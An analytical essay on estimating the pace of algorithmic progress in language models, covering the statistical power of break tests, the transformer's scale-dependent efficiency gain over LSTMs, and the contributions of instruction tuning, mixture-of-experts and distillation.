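Models from the same developer share code, data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models. An early version of the dataset that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 included 14 models from one paper on Meta's OPT family. They estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. By the standard formula for correlated observations, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), 14 such models provide about as much information about an average as two independent ones. Ho and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting the dataset to three models per paper, but three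 such models are still equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

Analysts who want to follow the frontier shrink the sample further by keeping only models that set a record. A record score partly reflects luck, since it had to beat every earlier score. It also depends on how many models were released. If scores in a given period follow a normal distribution, the best of five models will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty will be 1.9 above it. Records therefore jump when releases rise from five a year to twenty, even if the typical model is no better.

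Release dates are also uneven. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and in one version of its analysis it fills in the days between successive records with a straight line. This removes that distortion, but the interpolated days are not new evidence, so a test that treated 365 of them as 365 observations would greatly overstate the certainty of its result.

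Finally, capability scores are themselves estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4 in the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That interval is almost a third as wide as the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The scores also share errors, because they all depend on the same set of benchmarks. When Ho, Denain and colleagues refitted their scale to the same models with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the estimated pace of frontier progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year.

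They also tested their method on artificial models and benchmarks. They fitted two line segments to the leading models' scores and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long on average when the noise was raised from half the baseline to four times the baseline. The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of the simulations without any acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a positive result can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6. On real data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold.

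### Why a missing break is not evidence of continuity

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a break of a given size if one occurred. When power is low, a test will usually find no break whether or not there was one, so failing to find a break is only weak evidence that none occurred.

A break is hard to detect with few models because the typical prediction error for a single model is roughly as large as the effect of two years of algorithmic progress, or three doublings. Based on the prediction error reported earlier, the preferred formula of Ho and colleagues typically misses a held-out model's loss by about 0.22, while a year of algorithmic progress lowers loss by only about 0.1.

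Suppose the twelve made-up models had that much scatter and the pace doubled at the midpoint, from 0.8 doublings every six months to 1.6. The standard error of the estimated change would be about 1.0, which is larger than the change itself. An analyst would need about 150 independent models over the same six years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if she knew when the pace changed. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so detecting an acceleration one-third as large would take almost 1,400 models.

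Searching for the break date lowers power further, because it raises the threshold for significance. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics package, tests based on the largest statistic have much less power than tests that average over all the candidate dates. But the averaging tests don't indicate when the break happened.

Recent breaks are especially hard to find. Hansen recommends not looking for breaks in the last 15% of the data because estimates from so few points are misleading. In an evenly spaced series from 2012 to December 2026, that rule would exclude every date after about September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Andrews proposed a separate test for breaks near the end of a sample, but any test is still limited by how little data there is after the break.

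The date of a real break may still be uncertain. In Hansen's analysis of a possible break in the US output equation, one standard method gives a 90% interval for the date from 1979 to 1982. Another method, designed for small and moderate breaks, gives 1981 to 2011, the end of the data.

To argue for continuity, an analyst needs an interval for the change in pace that is narrow enough to exclude any change that would matter; a test that finds no break is not enough.

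### The cutoff-year test and a break around 2020

Ho and colleagues ran a test close to Chow's on their own data, with a scaling law in place of a straight line. They added a variable to their preferred formula, set to 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later ones, so that the doubling time could differ between the two groups. They repeated this for each cutoff year from 2016 to 2020.

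The median doubling time was shorter after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff and usually marginal for the others. Ho and colleagues conclude that the test gives no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and that it cannot rule out smaller changes because it is "statistically under-powered".

The five comparisons share most of their models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent results would be. Every comparison puts a 2015 paper in the "before" group and a 2021 paper in the "after" group. One real acceleration in 2017 could therefore also produce faster medians at neighbouring cutoffs. The 2017 result itself stands out from five cutoffs tried, so it needs some allowance for that search, and it relies on sparse data from before 2017.

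The test found no large change in pace in 2020. This is weak evidence against a dramatic break that year, but it is consistent with a moderate one. The preprint's interval for the doubling time spans a threefold range even when all the data are used and no break is estimated, and dividing the data makes estimates much less certain. When Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to only the 127 non-transformers, a little over half the sample, they got a doubling time of 8.8 months with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8, which is compatible with no progress at all. A change in doubling time from eight months to six could easily go unnoticed in such data.

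The comparison at 2020 may also understate a change. If the pace had already risen in 2017, the pre-2020 group would combine slow years with fast ones, making any further acceleration harder to see. The selection bias that Whitfill describes could have the same effect if it changed over time.

The test also covers only part of what people mean by a break around 2020. Like the eight-month estimate, it does not cover distillation, instruction tuning or reasoning models, so it could miss even a large break that began with one of them.

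## Was the early rate mostly the switch to the transformer?

The formula behind the eight-month doubling time includes each model's date but not the inventions the model used. Steady small improvements could therefore produce the same fitted rate as a single very large one. The two cases lead to different forecasts, because small improvements might well have continued after 2020, but developers could switch from recurrent networks to transformers only once.

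Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, released *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tried to trace the gains to particular inventions by training small language models with old and new methods and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the inventions they tested saved little compute. The transformer saved much more, and its savings grew with the size of the training run.

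### Small improvements, tested one at a time

An ablation experiment measures what a component contributes by removing it or replacing it with an older version. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. They replaced one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these models were very weak.

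| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates | SGD, which does not | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
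| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

The papers that introduced such methods generally reported larger gains. The results of independent tests also differ somewhat. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from rotary encoding at 1.7-fold.

Researchers usually estimate the combined efficiency gain from several changes by multiplying their separate gains. To test this method, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For all the tested changes together, including the step from an LSTM to a transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

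Their explanation is that components are suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. Similarly, Adam (the optimiser that AdamW is based on) helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. In the individual runs, the shortfall among the four transformer components is fairly small (2.7 against 3.55), but the shortfall for all the changes together is large by either method.

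Three other improvements are hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from the literature: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product of these three values and 7.9 is about 76. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated is almost 300 times larger.

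### How a gain can grow with compute

The ablations used tiny models, which may explain the gap. In their own small experiments, Sanderson and colleagues found that methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they expected to help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters, and retro and modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. The LSTMs followed a leading recipe from 2017 but left out dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Early LSTMs needed dropout to avoid overfitting small datasets. With plenty of web text, it only made the results worse, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

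The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. In the first version of the paper, it needed 6.3 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

This is a scale-dependent gain, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Let L be the loss above the floor, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.9. Suppose that the old method follows L = aC^(−α) and the new one follows L = bC^(−β), where C is training compute. (These exponents apply to compute, unlike the α and β in the Chinchilla formula, which apply to parameters and data.) To match the old method's loss at compute C, the new method needs compute C′, where

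bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

For example, suppose α is 0.075 for the LSTM, β is 0.10 for the transformer, and the gain is 8-fold at a loss of 5.3. These are round numbers chosen to resemble the measurements.

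| Loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8× |
| 3.6 | 10²⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 80× |
| 2.75 | 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²¹ | 800× |

The gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, even though the transformer itself is unchanged. The gain at a given scale also depends on which model's compute defines that scale. In this example, the gain at 10²² FLOP is about 250-fold if the LSTM uses that much compute and 1,600-fold if the transformer does. The formula uses the old method's compute, but Gundlach and colleagues use the transformer's when they add up the gains to 2023.

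### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent improvement in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* was a better way to divide training compute between model size and data, with no change to the network itself. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to leaving the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small model, out of the count of model size.

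To measure the effect of this error, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and compared the loss from each way of dividing the budget. The two rules nearly agree at a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, and diverge on either side of it. The gain from switching therefore shrinks as compute rises toward that budget and grows beyond it, reaching 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues had found a similar 4-fold gain, but for PaLM, whose training took nearly 200 times as much compute.

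The rule's dependence on scale may also explain why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

### The total by 2023

The revised paper combines these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute it assigns to the frontier in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale so that multiplicative gains can add up to 100%.

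| Step | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the transformer's gain at 725-fold and the total at 6,930-fold. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives the older total.

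The revised total works out to a doubling about every 11 months over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues use, or every nine months over the nine years that Ho and colleagues used for their 22,000-fold figure. Neither is far from the eight-month estimate, given how uncertain that estimate is.

The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. It leaves out better datasets and tokenization, which would raise it to about 16,000 using the rough values given earlier. We can conclude little from this close match, because both totals could be wrong by more than the gap between them.

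The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget. That figure comes from a trend line for notable models and is well below the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At GPT-3's budget, the same curves would make the advantage nearly three times larger.

### Why Ho and colleagues found a smaller gain

Ho and colleagues had made their own estimate of the transformer's contribution. They added a factor to their formula that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage, and estimated that percentage at 4.6%. They then calculated how much compute a model of another type would need to make up the difference. Their preprint gave 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of all algorithmic gains. The version published at NeurIPS raised this to 9.6 times, or about 23%.

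The result differs from 352-fold mainly because this formula gives every architecture the same exponents, so the transformer can start out ahead but can't improve faster with scale. Its estimated gain barely changes over a thousandfold increase in compute, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. In the example above, the same increase would multiply the gain by ten.

If transformers do improve faster with scale, the shared exponents also affect the estimate of yearly progress. Large transformers would have lower losses than the formula predicts from their size and data. Since they are also among the newest models, the fit could attribute the difference to their dates. A gain from using an existing invention at a larger scale would then look like a series of new inventions.

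This would also fit the cutoff-year test, in which only 2017, the year the transformer appeared, showed a pronounced difference in pace. However, that result relies on sparse early data.

Ho and colleagues tried three versions of the formula that allow for other scaling exponents, including ones that change over time. These versions predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred one, so the published results don't show whether the exponents changed.

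Direct comparisons from the years around 2017 fall in between. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the translation results in the original transformer paper. The lower figure compares a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to another model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The upper figure compares a transformer to an ensemble, which combines several models and so uses a lot of compute for a modest improvement. Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain also came from translation. The 60-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues appears to be Hernandez and Brown's figure, which Ho and colleagues quoted.

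In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at about 91-fold for training runs in 2017 and 725-fold for those in 2023. By these estimates, the gain grew about eightfold in six years only because developers used more compute.

### The same models can show fast progress or none

As a result, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains modern mixture-of-experts transformers with ever more compute but never changes the method. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

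The 63% comes from growth in compute. Frontier training compute has risen about 4.2-fold a year. In the earlier example, the gain grows as the cube root of the transformer's compute. The cube root of 4.2 is about 1.61, so the gain grows about 61% a year. If compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too.

On a chart of efficiency relative to LSTMs, a single switch to transformers would appear as a jump (a level shift) followed by a steeper line (a slope change). On a chart of efficiency relative to dense transformers, the models after the switch would form a flat line.

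Holding compute fixed is one way to separate the effect of the transformer from that of growing compute. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought, a research organisation, compares the gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, so efficiency rose far more slowly once developers had made the switch.

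### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments to the frontier. By the 6ND approximation, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the calculation for 2023 extends the transformer's curve to about 65,000 times that. The LSTM's curve has to extend much further, because matching the 2023 transformer, even without the last 2.6-fold gain, would take an LSTM about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 500 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

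Over such distances, a small error in the LSTM's exponent greatly changes the estimated gain. In the earlier example, an exponent of 0.075 gives a gain of about 1,700-fold for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An exponent of 0.080 gives about 450-fold, and 0.070 gives about 8,100-fold. In the sensitivity analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, the totals range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

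However, even at the lowest total, the transformer would still be the largest source of progress. If all the uncertainty is in the comparison with the LSTM, so that the 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold gains stay the same, the transformer accounts for about a 50-fold gain, or more than 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Poor tuning could have made the LSTM's exponent wrong. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning each design's learning rate, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. In the first version, the transformer's exponent was 0.094, within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an independent study that used the same tokenizer. There was no similar check for the LSTM.

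The LSTMs also had only one layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they grew. One layer worked better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested, but it may not be the best choice at a billion times the compute. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which could bias the result in the other direction, because transformers may have a greater advantage on longer texts.

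Earlier research is mixed on whether architecture affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and a study of translation that found little difference between pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. The translation study measured how loss falls with more data, so it doesn't directly test their result.

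*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute. This suggests that the large gap reflects the LSTMs of 2017 rather than recurrent networks in general. Those LSTMs are still the right comparison for measuring historical progress, because they are what developers had at the time, but the gap doesn't show that only the transformer could have produced the gains.

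### What is left after the switch

The evidence suggests that the switch to the transformer produced most of the measured gains up to 2023, although the exact size of its contribution is very uncertain. This weakens the case for extending the eight-month doubling time past 2020. Leading developers had already adopted the transformer by then, and they corrected Kaplan's rule two years later. Neither change can happen again, though the transformer and the corrected rule still gain a larger advantage over the methods they replaced as training budgets grow.

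Without the switch, the other gains in the revised total, 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold, multiply to 9.6-fold. Spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is roughly a doubling every 22 months. If better datasets and tokenization added another 4.8-fold in the same years, the doubling time falls to about 13 months. The direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues at a fixed loss don't confirm or rule out a slower rate, because their halving times ranged from about 6 to 17 months across the two versions of the paper.

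A more recent comparison between transformers gives a rate closer to the rough calculation. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, a 2.5-fold gain from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The last two multiply to 40-fold, a doubling about every 16 months. But the split is a guess by a writer who says he has no experience training language models, and the test measures more than loss.

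None of this rules out faster progress after 2020, because a new method whose advantage grows with scale could improve on the transformer as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Forethought argues that larger budgets may allow improvements that researchers could not have found or used before, and that these may differ in number and size from past ones. Such a method could also be hard to recognise early. The transformer's advantage was only 6- to 8-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a future method might even do worse than its predecessor in small tests.

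A test for a structural break should measure the old and new rates against the same reference algorithm. An early rate measured against LSTMs includes the growing benefit of the transformer, while a later rate measured among transformers does not. Comparing the two could show a slowdown even if researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace, or hide a speed-up if they began finding them faster.

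## What changed with instruction tuning, mixture-of-experts and distillation?

Since 2020, developers have adopted several methods that do more than refine the transformer. Instruction tuning makes models far more useful without lowering their loss. Mixture-of-experts lowers loss for a given amount of compute, so loss-based measures capture its gains. Distillation makes small models look very efficient, largely because compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the large models they were distilled from.

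### Instruction tuning

A pretrained model continues a text in some plausible way, which may not be what the user wants. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 and InstructGPT received the same French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story.

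To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate, and ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict human preferences. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues put the compute for fine-tuning at 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for training GPT-3 (about 5 × 10²¹ and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). That is still only 1.6% of GPT-3's training compute, though it is about five times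 the share that Davidson and colleagues estimated from the size of the fine-tuning data.

Davidson and colleagues multiply two comparisons to get their gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions. Starting from a well-prompted GPT-3, training on the contractors' examples helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then helped more than making it another 130 times larger. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to size, and the combined gain is 30 × 130 = 3,900. But the largest GPT-3 was only about 130 times as large as the smallest in the comparison, so nobody has observed a 3,900-fold gain. The figure also favors the instruction-tuned models because the contractors' preferences were both the training target and the test.

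InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage made the model worse on some standard tests. Mixing pretraining text into this stage recovered much of the lost performance, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation.

### Why loss can get worse

Tuned models are also worse at predicting ordinary text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and chat transcripts. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine, even after the researchers trained both versions further on the same kind of text as the test.

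The likely reason is that tuning concentrates probability on fewer continuations. Suppose a sentence can continue with either of two words, and real texts use each half the time. A base model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A tuned model that gives one word 90% and the other 10% has an average loss of ½(−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1), or 1.20. The tuned model writes more consistently but predicts other people's writing less accurately. When the tuned models that Li and colleagues studied continued their own text, their top choice had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for the base models.

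More training doesn't have this effect by itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can make random choices with specified probabilities and scores the error from 0 to 1. The base model Qwen2.5 and a version trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text had similar errors, 0.203 and 0.168. The instruction-tuned version's error was 0.540.

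*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base and tuned models rank the same token first in most positions. The differences mainly affect style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and a base model behaves much like a tuned one if its prompt contains suitable context. The models' losses can still differ, because loss depends on token probabilities, and two models that agree on the most likely token can give it very different probabilities. Together, these results suggest that instruction tuning mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use. A loss-based estimate would show no progress from it, or a slight decline.

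### Other improvements after pretraining

Instruction tuning is one of many post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. They calculated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the gains exceeded 5-fold on at least some tests, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. The table gives four examples.

| Enhancement | Gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
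|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20× on questions about facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26× on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5× on science tests, over 67× on some maths tests | 10% | 1× |

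None of these methods alters the pretraining run, so none affects its loss. Two of them also replace training compute with inference compute, which the gain excludes.

The numbers are rough. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning exaggerates the gain because it relies on a very large model that Google had trained on too little data. The measure is also unreliable where a bigger pretraining run would barely raise the score. Fine-tuning on scientific text and taking a majority vote among answers gives a calculated gain of 1.2 million-fold on one maths test, which Davidson and colleagues consider implausible. They also expect diminishing returns from combining several enhancements on the same task.

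### Mixture-of-experts

In each layer of a standard transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

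A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those that process a given token. The 6 in C ≈ 6ND stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. An expert that the router doesn't select for a token performs none of these operations, so N must be the number of active parameters.

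In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group compared a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both models on the same trillion tokens.

Mixture-of-experts: 6 × (0.85 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dense: 6 × (6.1 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

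The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower training loss than the dense model with about a seventh of the compute. An analyst who used its total parameters would estimate its compute at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, almost three times the dense model's.

A measure based on pretraining loss captures this kind of gain if compute is counted correctly. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) finds that, at the same training compute, loss keeps falling as the active share of the model shrinks.

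### How large is the gain?

Published estimates of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts range from less than 2-fold to more than 40-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 2-fold, based on a review of earlier comparisons. It gives less weight to the larger gain in *OLMoE* (2024), on the grounds that the comparison was not controlled for compute. But the two models in *OLMoE* had the same number of active parameters, so each token took the same compute, and the mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one after about a third of the tokens. A 3-fold gain therefore looks credible at the one model size tested.

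The saving in time was smaller. All the experts take up memory even when idle, and the mixture-of-experts model processed 23,600 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. Training was therefore only about twice as fast.

Several later studies find that the gain grows with compute. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports an average gain of about 3-fold between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with larger gains at the upper end. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that the advantage increases with model size and the number of experts. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula to the results. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter. It also implies that, at 10²² FLOP, activating an ever smaller share of the experts could at most roughly double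 the 7-fold gain.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) gives by far the highest figures, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold above 10²⁵. The 40-fold figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the 20-fold figure is several times what the Ant Group experiments found at similar compute. Expert size may explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues found that splitting the network into ever smaller experts eventually raises the loss, and that this happens sooner when tokens are divided unevenly among experts.

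Earlier evidence pointed in the opposite direction. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which the benefits of routing shrank as models grew. That study used a fixed amount of data, so its larger models may have had too little training to benefit from their extra parameters.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known large mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters in total, and its final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 30.84 million GPU hours on the more powerful H100. Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance to be comparable or worse, so DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well with about one-eleventh of the GPU hours, despite having more parameters in total.

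This comparison combines the effect of mixture-of-experts with those of other changes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also credits a more compact form of attention and mixed-precision training, which does some of the arithmetic with fewer digits. Lower precision speeds up training without removing any operations, so it increases DeepSeek's advantage in hours but not in FLOP. The difference in chips, by contrast, hides some of DeepSeek's advantage. The comparison also uses finished models, so better post-training could account for part of the result.

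Sanderson and colleagues have more confidence in a 7-fold speed-up for Google's earlier Switch Transformer, because both models in that comparison used the same compute per token. Their range for mixture-of-experts is 7- to 11-fold.

### Which methods need large amounts of compute?

Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They classified seven methods from the literature and tested five of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

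| Method | Class | Gain from literature | 50M model | 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when answering) | dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
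| Rotary encoding of positions | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

The experiments support the classification only weakly. Even in the larger model, the two compute-dependent methods did not quite break even. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods dropped from 3.5-fold in the smaller model to 1.8-fold in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and short training runs may have distorted both results. The Ant Group experiments are much better evidence that the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale.

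The table also shows that FLOP counts miss some speedups. FlashAttention performs roughly the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, so its gain is 1, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Josephson, a co-author of the study, estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. However, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, finds that researchers could have developed half of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or with only eight H100 chips. The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by their gains. A method can also take little compute to develop but help mainly in large models, and mixture-of-experts first proved useful in fairly small ones.

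### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer collects a set of prompts, has a large "teacher" model answer them, and trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the answers. In another version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student model trained to imitate GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's detailed explanations in response to a large and varied set of complex questions. This added only about 2.5% to Orca's original training compute. Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had used about ten times as much compute, so the gain appears to be equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute.

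That calculation leaves out the compute used to train Orca's teachers. Training Orca took about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed its figures, but Davidson and colleagues estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and between 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, with a midpoint of about 7.7 × 10²³. The table shows how Orca's apparent gain over GPT-3.5 changes when some of the teachers' training compute is added to Orca's. It excludes the much smaller amount of compute used to generate the answers.

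| Share of teachers' compute included | Orca's total (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 × 10²² | 9.4× |
| 1/100 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.7× |
| 1/30 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1× |
| All | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.04× |

How much of the teachers' training compute to count depends on the question. Orca's developers did save compute, because OpenAI had already trained the teachers for other purposes. But the result does not show that anyone could have built a model as good as ChatGPT from scratch with a tenth of the compute. With the teachers' training counted in full, this route took 27 times as much compute as training GPT-3.5.

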